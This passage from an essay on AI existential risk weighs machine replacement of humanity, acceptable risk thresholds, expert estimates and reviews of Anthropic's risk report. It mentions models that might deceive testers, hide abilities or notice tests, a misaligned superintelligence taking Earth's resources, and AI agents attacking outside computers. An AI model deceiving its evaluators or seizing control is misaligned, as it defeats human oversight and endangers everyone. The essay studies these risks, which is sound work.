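Philosophers disagree about how bad that future would be overall. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering would consider it very good if the other 999,999 lives in every million were happy. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for somebody else's torture. They would prefer an empty cosmos, and perhaps even Bostrom's paperclip machine, to a civilisation that was almost entirely happy. Even with equal weights, the possibility of greater suffering can make the takeover worse in expectation than a lifeless universe. If the miserable civilisation in the calculation above were worth −300 instead of −100, the expected value of the takeover would fall from 10 to −10.

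A machine whose goals have nothing to do with minds may be less dangerous in this respect than one with a distorted version of human values. Soares, writing on the same website as the defence of cosmopolitan values, imagines a superintelligence that fills galaxies with puppet shows of vaguely human figures whose dances satisfy drives the machine picked up in training. The puppets in his story feel nothing. If they could feel, the result might be far worse than a galaxy full of paperclips.

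A future run by humans could also involve suffering. People already raise tens of billions of animals a year on farms, many in miserable conditions, and they might treat conscious machines no better. Anyone who objects to a machine takeover because of the suffering it might cause should also worry about a cruel human future, though the difference is that people can sometimes persuade each other to stop.

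### Whether a better outcome would justify the killing

Suppose all these doubts were mistaken. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask what they call the Difficult Question: if people could replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect, and all humans would die as a result, should they do it?

Most people would say that a machine civilisation could not make up for the loss of humanity. Similarly, if a landlord kills a gloomy tenant in her sleep so that a cheerful family of five can have her flat, there may be more happiness in the building afterwards. This doesn't make up for the murder, because the family's happiness does her no good. Yudkowsky and Soares welcome the idea of building minds that surpass humanity, but they compare killing everyone who stands in the way of such a future to the behaviour of a supervillain.

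A utilitarian usually condemns the landlord by pointing to the fear he would spread and the chance that he has misjudged the family. Replacement would leave no humans to be afraid, and Baum and Owe's question rules out mistakes. So a utilitarian who wants to reject replacement has to give up the idea that the best outcome always justifies the means. Many moral theories reject that idea. A contractualist can appeal to the complaint of any one person the machine would kill, and someone who believes in rights can say that people may not be killed to make a better world.

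These are objections to killing people, so they don't show that the world afterwards would be worse. Someone can think a machine civilisation would be wonderful and still think it wrong to create one by killing eight billion people.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in AI Frontiers, that these ideas had become a practical danger. The essay describes conscious AIs as possible "utility monsters", a term from a thought experiment about a creature that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Bostrom prefer "super-beneficiary", and have discussed a compromise in which such beings get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks likens the human share to a terrarium, and thinks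 the split shows whether utilitarians would choose humans or AIs if they couldn't have both.

Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence and energy use and often appeal to natural selection. He considers utilitarians the greater threat, because they are more common in the industry and their concern for others makes their views easier to defend in public. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and about 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

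Hendrycks's argument does not require anyone to want extinction. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of every part of society. An employee who thought this would lock in a poor future might secretly release an AI with utilitarian values, accepting some risk that humans would die out. He calls this an insider threat and wants the government to block such people's influence once AI can do most of the research itself.

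The evidence that such people run the companies is weak. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect people at Anthropic with effective altruism, but we can infer little from these connections about what anyone there would do. He quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he concedes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler. Hendrycks also accepts that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction.

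Effective altruists answered him in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One wrote that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. He or she added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, might suffer, or might not build a flourishing future. Another pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, so even someone who wants a universe of happy machines needs to solve alignment first. A third replied that a misaligned machine might still be very good at maximising its own wellbeing. That is possible, but only if the machine had that goal and could feel.

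Critics also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes its conclusions. One commenter observed that slave owners would have disliked them too. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which says people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A critic noted that the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

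I think the replies weaken Hendrycks's alternative more than his warning. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't prove that impartiality is wrong, but he can worry about a few people secretly acting on utilitarianism without having to refute it. The reply about alignment helps only if the employee in his example knows that alignment remains unsolved. An employee who wrongly believed that an AI shared their values could release it with good intentions.

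### What Musk meant by a biological bootloader

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took him to mean that machines should replace us. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to mean that humanity was building its successor species.

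Musk had used the same image in August 2014, but as a warning. He hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. He added that this unfortunately looked more and more likely, according to the Spanish version of the message in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) describes the new post as Musk recasting that warning while still having concerns about AI safety.

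By "super intelligence", Musk may have meant AI in general, including AI that travels with people. His post was a reply to a user who had remarked that Musk was already calling it SI in 2014. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had announced the day before that he would say "SI" instead of "AI", following President Trump. The metaphor also leaves his meaning unclear, because a bootloader gives up control once it has run, but the computer doesn't delete it.

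Musk was clearer in an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more but doesn't think humans should give way to it. He wants them to remain as a backstop, since nobody knows how robust digital minds will be. His favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where powerful AIs look after people and help them flourish. He also repeated the story of his break with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a speciesist for insisting that humans survive.

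That counts against Marcus's reading, although Musk gave the interview after two months of criticism and may have softened his view. The October post mentions no role for humans after the machines leave for the stars, and it calls that outcome a success.

### Dividing the cosmos

Machines might have a claim to the future and humans certainly do, but there may be room for both. Bostrom proposed a way to divide it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Häggström (2021) discusses in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing of value. The best use of matter would then be "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence that did what was best would take us apart. Bostrom suggested turning almost everything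 into hedonium but keeping a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could live for billions of years.

The machines' side gives up only a tiny share of the cosmos. Bostrom writes of a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, and even if only Ord's 20 billion are within reach, the preserve takes one part in 20 billion. But a strict utilitarian would count the lives given up. If the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital lives, one galaxy's share is about 5 × 10⁴⁷, vastly more than all the humans who have ever lived. A utilitarian who accepts the preserve therefore accepts that something besides the total matters, or that it is worth giving up a great deal for peace or as insurance against being wrong.

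Humans give up all the other galaxies and accept pleasure alone as a good enough use for them. For Yudkowsky and Soares that would be an enormous concession, because they regard a universe of tiny blissful brains as a tragedy. Someone who only wants humanity to survive loses almost nothing. Hendrycks's terrarium is also larger than it sounds if the 0.01 per cent is a share of the galaxies within reach, since that would be 2 million galaxies.

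Baum and Owe would set aside a smaller region, preserving Earth and some space around it for humans and other existing life. They would rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary lies and what counts as value, which could include biodiversity as well as happiness. Moravec suggested a similar division in 1998, in which advanced machines would pursue their goals away from Earth while ordinary humans kept the planet.

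Under Baum and Owe's proposal, supporters of replacement would give up Earth and its neighbourhood, while humans and other Earth life would give up spreading any further. The area left to Earth life could still include the whole Solar System or even the whole Milky Way. People who want to leave the cosmos in its natural state would have to concede nearly all of it. Baum and Owe are unsympathetic to them, arguing that turning Earth into a dead planet would plainly be bad, so turning dead planets into something more like Earth seems good. They would allow further preserves around any worlds found to have their own life. They call the case for their proposal strong but not definitive, and admit that they can't rule out the argument for replacing everything.

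They also see the division as a hedge. If an AI misread an instruction to maximise happiness and filled the cosmos with smiley faces, life on Earth would still have value. But they acknowledge that the boundary might fail. A misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to leave the Earth and the Sun alone, since they would be its nearest resources. Both compromises therefore depend on people being able to hold a superintelligence to an agreement after it has become far more powerful than they are. Developers who could do that would have solved much of the alignment problem and would not need to let the machine replace anyone.

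## Setting a limit on the risk

Suppose you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) expects any sane passenger to refuse. He thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason to hold back when deciding whether to release a powerful new system.

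Refusing the driver is easy because the expected loss is far greater than the time saved. If each person in the car has forty good years left, a 1 per cent chance of death means an expected loss of 146 days each. Saving five minutes would justify a risk of only about one in four million.

Häggström then considers a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth in place of the present population, the expected toll is 10 billion.

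Spread over everyone alive, those 8,000 deaths amount to a loss of about 21 minutes of life per person, which seems acceptable in return for a useful product. So someone who counts only people now alive can't set a limit without knowing how much good the system would do. Someone who counts future people equally must weigh 10 billion expected deaths, more than the whole present population, so even saving every living person from death would not make up for the risk.

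### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously, but he doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses can lead to absurd results. He would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Crossing a street is probably more dangerous than that, even to the world as a whole, because minor events can have global effects, as when a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. But if we count the 10⁵⁸ digital lives that Bostrom thinks possible, a 10⁻³⁰ risk means 10²⁸ expected deaths, which, taken literally, would rule out even crossing a street.

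The best-known argument of this kind is Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to live as a believer because any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every finite loss. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises to use magical powers to reward Pascal the next day if he hands over his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Pascal could reply that larger promises are less credible, but their credibility need not fall as fast as the promised reward grows.

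Ignoring very small probabilities altogether leads to a problem, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). They imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely reduces the chance of getting it. After 50,000 swaps, she has about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will almost certainly die that night.

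If she accepts every swap, she is reckless. If she refuses one, she gives up an enormously larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in her chances. Her only other option is to say that every swap improved her position but the last ticket is still worse than the first, in which case "better than" doesn't rank the tickets consistently. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of these three consequences.

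A rule of ignoring small probabilities is also easy to exploit. If developers may ignore any risk below one in a million, a company could divide a project into a million steps, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. It could then ignore the risk of every step, even though the total risk would be about one in a thousand.

Infinite values cause further problems. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom points out that the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many people. If so, the totals of happiness and suffering are already infinite, and killing 8 billion people changes neither. A utilitarian who ranks outcomes by their totals would have to be indifferent to those deaths. Counting only the difference an act makes avoids that conclusion, but then even a tiny chance of making an infinite difference outweighs any finite difference. One person could argue for superintelligence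 because it might discover how to create infinite happiness, and another could oppose it because it might create infinite suffering. The expected value would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

These problems mainly affect arguments that rely on tiny probabilities or infinite stakes. They are no reason to ignore a 10 per cent chance that everyone alive will die. Häggström now regards counting future generations as an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

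Some decision theorists object to expected value for a different reason, which is that it gives too little weight to the worst outcomes. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses risk-weighted expected value as an alternative. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents how cautious the person is. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 99 per cent chance counts as only 98 per cent. The earlier release, with a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 million lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion, had an expected gain of 19 million lives. With r(p) = p², that gain becomes a loss of 61 million. So moderate caution is enough to reverse the verdict, even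 without counting future people.

But the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, because a long future could contain an astronomical amount of suffering. Someone cautious enough about that possibility might prefer humanity to end soon.

### Schell's rule against gambling with everything

The journalist Jonathan Schell tried to avoid such calculations in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), his book about nuclear war. Scientists knew then that a large nuclear war might end the human species, but not whether it would. Schell argued that people have "no right to gamble" with extinction, because if they lose, nobody will ever get another chance. He wrote that the stake is in effect infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people should treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty. The philosopher Hans Jonas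 had defended a similar ban in 1979.

Taken literally, Schell's rule would forbid both crossing the street and staying at home, since each has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Refusing to build a superintelligence also carries a risk, because humanity might die out in a pandemic that the machine would have prevented. If any chance of extinction is as bad as certain extinction, every option is equally bad, and a 1 per cent risk is no better than a 99 per cent one.

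A defender of Schell could instead say that we should always choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and consider other benefits only to break ties. This rule at least ranks the options. It would forbid any release whose only benefit was to make people richer or healthier. But it would require building a superintelligence if doing so reduced the total risk even slightly. Bostrom argued this way in 2003 for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. The rule would also require people to give up almost anything for a slightly better chance of survival.

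Schell was writing about thousands of warheads that two governments had built and aimed at each other, a far greater danger than crossing a street. A weaker version of his rule would forbid knowingly creating a substantial chance of extinction. That is much easier to accept, but someone has to decide how large a chance counts as substantial.

### The Faust parameter and how risks add up

As Häggström explains, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from continued AI development that a person would accept before wanting to halt it. Aaronson's own is 2 per cent, which he defends by pointing out that many other things might wipe humanity out and AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, saying only that his limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he believes is well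 into double-digit percentages.

A 2 per cent risk to 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, so Aaronson's figure is not especially cautious. The limit people set will also depend on how bad they think extinction is. Knutsson (2022) notes that people who think human extinction would be less bad than continued existence may judge differently whether a technology with large benefits is worth the risk.

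Aaronson's 2 per cent applies to the development of AI as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately. If Altman could accept a 2 per cent risk for GPT-5, he could accept the same risk for GPT-6, and other companies could accept it for their own models. If each release has an independent probability q of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − q)ⁿ.

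| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

If each release has a 2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, 35 releases are more likely than not to do so. Keeping the total risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent would mean limiting each to about 0.058 per cent, or one in 1,700. Competing companies would also have to share that 2 per cent total. If five companies each took a 2 per cent risk, the total would be nearly 10 per cent.

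The formula assumes the risks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 2 per cent is the chance that a certain training method is unsafe. If the method is safe, all 35 releases are safe, so the total risk stays at about 2 per cent. But this is only reassuring if the later systems resemble the earlier ones, because a method that works on a weak system may fail on a much more capable one.

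OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's paper. Neither GPT-5 nor the stronger systems that OpenAI and its competitors have released since have caused a catastrophe, although OpenAI's agents did attack outside computers in the incident that Amodei describes. This record is fairly weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that every release carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and that no release carries any. After twenty releases without a catastrophe, they should still think there is a 40 per cent chance that every release carries the 2 per cent risk. Their estimate of the danger should be higher still if they suspect that it begins only at a level of capability that no system has reached yet.

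### The first atomic bomb test

People have already had to decide whether to take a small risk of destroying everything. In 1942, while planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough heat to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found errors in Teller's calculation and thought this couldn't happen, but others kept checking.

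The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the project, had told her he would have stopped the work if the calculations had put the chance of disaster above about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure Häggström found troubling for a single AI product. Bethe later said that Buck had misunderstood and that ignition was impossible rather than unlikely.

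In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why the air would not burn. Hot air radiates energy away faster than fusion can replace it, so any fire would die out. But as Häggström points out, they wrote in the last sentence that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Physicists had already exploded the first bomb without that work, in the Trinity test of July 1945. The people who went ahead with the test can't have read the warning, though they knew the main calculations.

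Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but called for more research on the risks.

By the time of the Trinity test, the main reason for hurrying had gone. Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The war with Japan continued, so delay could still do harm. But a few people in the secret project accepted the remaining doubt about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and everyone else learned about it afterwards.

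### Particle colliders and empty space

Physicists have also asked whether a particle collider could destroy the world. Before the Brookhaven laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, a committee reviewed three possible disasters. The collider might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. It might also set off vacuum decay.

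Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision could then create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No probe could outrun it, so the loss would be irreversible. Like a superintelligence that launched probes, a collider that caused vacuum decay would do permanent damage far beyond Earth.

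The main argument for safety was that similar collisions had long occurred in nature without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and each other, often with more energy than a collider can produce. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983 to show that no collider of the time could trigger vacuum decay. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, it calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the machine's whole programme about a hundred thousand times.

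A cosmic ray hits the Earth so fast that anything it produces is likely to fly straight through, while a black hole from a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano resolved this problem by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast-moving black holes and have survived for billions of years.

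The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could have observed its destruction. Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by looking at when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay and similar disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

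The physicist Adrian Kent thought that the Brookhaven reviews had treated their cosmic-ray figures as reassuring when, on their own, they weren't. One group had used cosmic-ray evidence to show that the risk of a strangelet disaster was below one in 50 million. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), Kent multiplied this limit by the 6 billion people then alive and found that it still allowed an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. The official committee's most cautious figure allowed up to 60,000. The committee also had theoretical reasons, which it considered decisive, for thinking that a disaster was impossible.

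Developers of superintelligence have no comparable record from nature, because nothing like a superintelligence has ever existed on Earth. The nearest equivalent is the absence of visible alien machines, which is much harder to interpret than the survival of the Moon.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

A calculation that puts a risk at one in a billion is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who used the Large Hadron Collider as their example in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), write the total probability of disaster as:

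P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a seemingly sound argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶, and the expected toll rises from 8 deaths to 8,000. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻¹² would barely change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake.

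Mistakes of this kind have happened. In 1954 bomb designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had run the Trinity test, expected a device called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert.

Adding a second safety argument helps far more than making the first more precise, provided the two can't fail for the same reason. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. The collider physicists had several such arguments, based on cosmic rays, dense stars and particle theory.

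The risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest figure to justify. One in 1,000 may be far too high for colliders, since physicists had no particular reason to expect a disaster, but far too low for a superintelligence. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at one in 10,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about 1 per cent, a hundred times the developer's estimate.

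Häggström thinks that the tests AI companies run before releasing a model are flawed in just this way. Testers can trust the results only if the model isn't deceiving them, but whether it would deceive them is one of the things the tests need to establish. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter. They also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe, so a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate them.

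### What experts estimate

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to McGreevy (2026) in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger and reports that he considers current risks low.

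His estimate is not unusual in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei, who gives a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. In a survey that year of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

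Other forecasters give much lower figures. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.12 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone now alive, even the sceptics' figure would mean 9.6 million expected deaths.

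Safety regulators have more practice at setting limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), calls it intolerable to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, a hundred times that limit. The sceptics' estimate averages about one in 60,000 a year, below the limit.

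But that limit concerns the danger to one person at a time. The same regulator proposes that a single accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 8 billion would be allowed no more than once in 800 billion years. The sceptics' estimate is more than ten million times higher than that.

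The regulator never meant its rule to stretch so far. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year, which is already 800,000 times the stretched limit. A more workable limit might be that no company should add more to humanity's yearly risk than nature does. Superintelligence would still exceed this limit on any of these estimates.

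All of the estimates are guesses to some degree. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that anything extreme enough to end humanity has either been very improbable in the past or has no precedent, so its probability is deeply uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on the companies' own alignment tests may show only that the models learned in training to do well on those tests. But for superintelligence to add no more to humanity's yearly risk than nature does, even the sceptics' estimate would have to be about 16 times too high, and an estimate of 10 per cent over ten years would have to be about 10,000 times too high.

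### What METR found at Anthropic

Detailed evidence about particular systems comes mostly from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for instance, describes it as "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. If such misalignment exists, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that the models may hide some of their abilities or notice tests more often than the company believes.

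*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap has little to do with misalignment, but it shows that a safeguard can fail for a long time while its makers rely on it.

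METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's argument three times this year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. The reviewers thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

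Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's comments changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It added that these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

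Hubinger's estimate and METR's findings don't conflict, since METR assessed existing models and Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. The formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg shows how a low risk could become a high one even if the safety argument gets no worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is wrong about its models' alignment. If the models are so weak that such an error would lead to catastrophe in no more than one case in 10,000, it adds a risk of at most 0.003 per cent. If the same error in a later generation would lead to catastrophe in one case in ten, it adds a risk of 3 per cent, which is above even Aaronson's limit.

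A company that relies on its models being weak therefore needs a point at which it will stop unless it has found a better argument. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds between its February and August reports, including the one for automated AI research. Nathan Calvin objects that it dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. New evidence can be a good reason to move a threshold, but a company under pressure to release its next model will accept evidence for raising it more readily than evidence for lowering it.

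## Weighing the risk against the cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. For this reason Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a player who puts the revolver down is safe, whereas people would keep dying if humanity stopped trying to build superintelligence.

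Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease might kill her first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could "equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

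He works within the person-affecting view, judging the operation only by what it does for people now alive. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

### The 97 per cent threshold

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years or so on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises expected lifespan when:

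(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general formula also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The table gives the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
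|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row describes a machine that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because it cures many diseases but not ageing. Unless life also improves a great deal, the argument for accepting a very high risk depends mostly on assuming that ageing can be cured. Even 33 per cent is far above Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 per cent.

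### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, developers can delay the launch and use the time to make the machine safer. Suppose that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Take 100 people and a launch that has a 50 per cent chance of killing them all. If the developers launch now, 50 people survive on average. If they wait a year, an average of 2.5 people die before the launch, but the risk falls to 45 per cent and the expected number of survivors rises to 53.6 (97.5 × 0.55). If the initial risk were only 10 per cent, waiting a year would lower the expected number of survivors from 90 to 88.7.

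So waiting pays at first and stops paying once the risk is low enough. If p is the current risk, waiting adds 0.10 × p a year to the chance of a good launch. It takes away 0.025 × (1 − p), since a death during the wait changes the result only if the launch would have gone well. The two are equal when:

p = 0.025/(0.025 + 0.10) = 20%

Reducing the risk from 50 per cent to 20 per cent takes about nine years (ln(0.50/0.20)/0.10). About 20 of the 100 people will have died by then, but the expected number who survive the launch rises from 50 to 64.

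This calculation leaves out the value of the years people live before the launch and the deaths that still occur after it. Bostrom includes both and gets 9.4 years for the same case. The table shows some of his other results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
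| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

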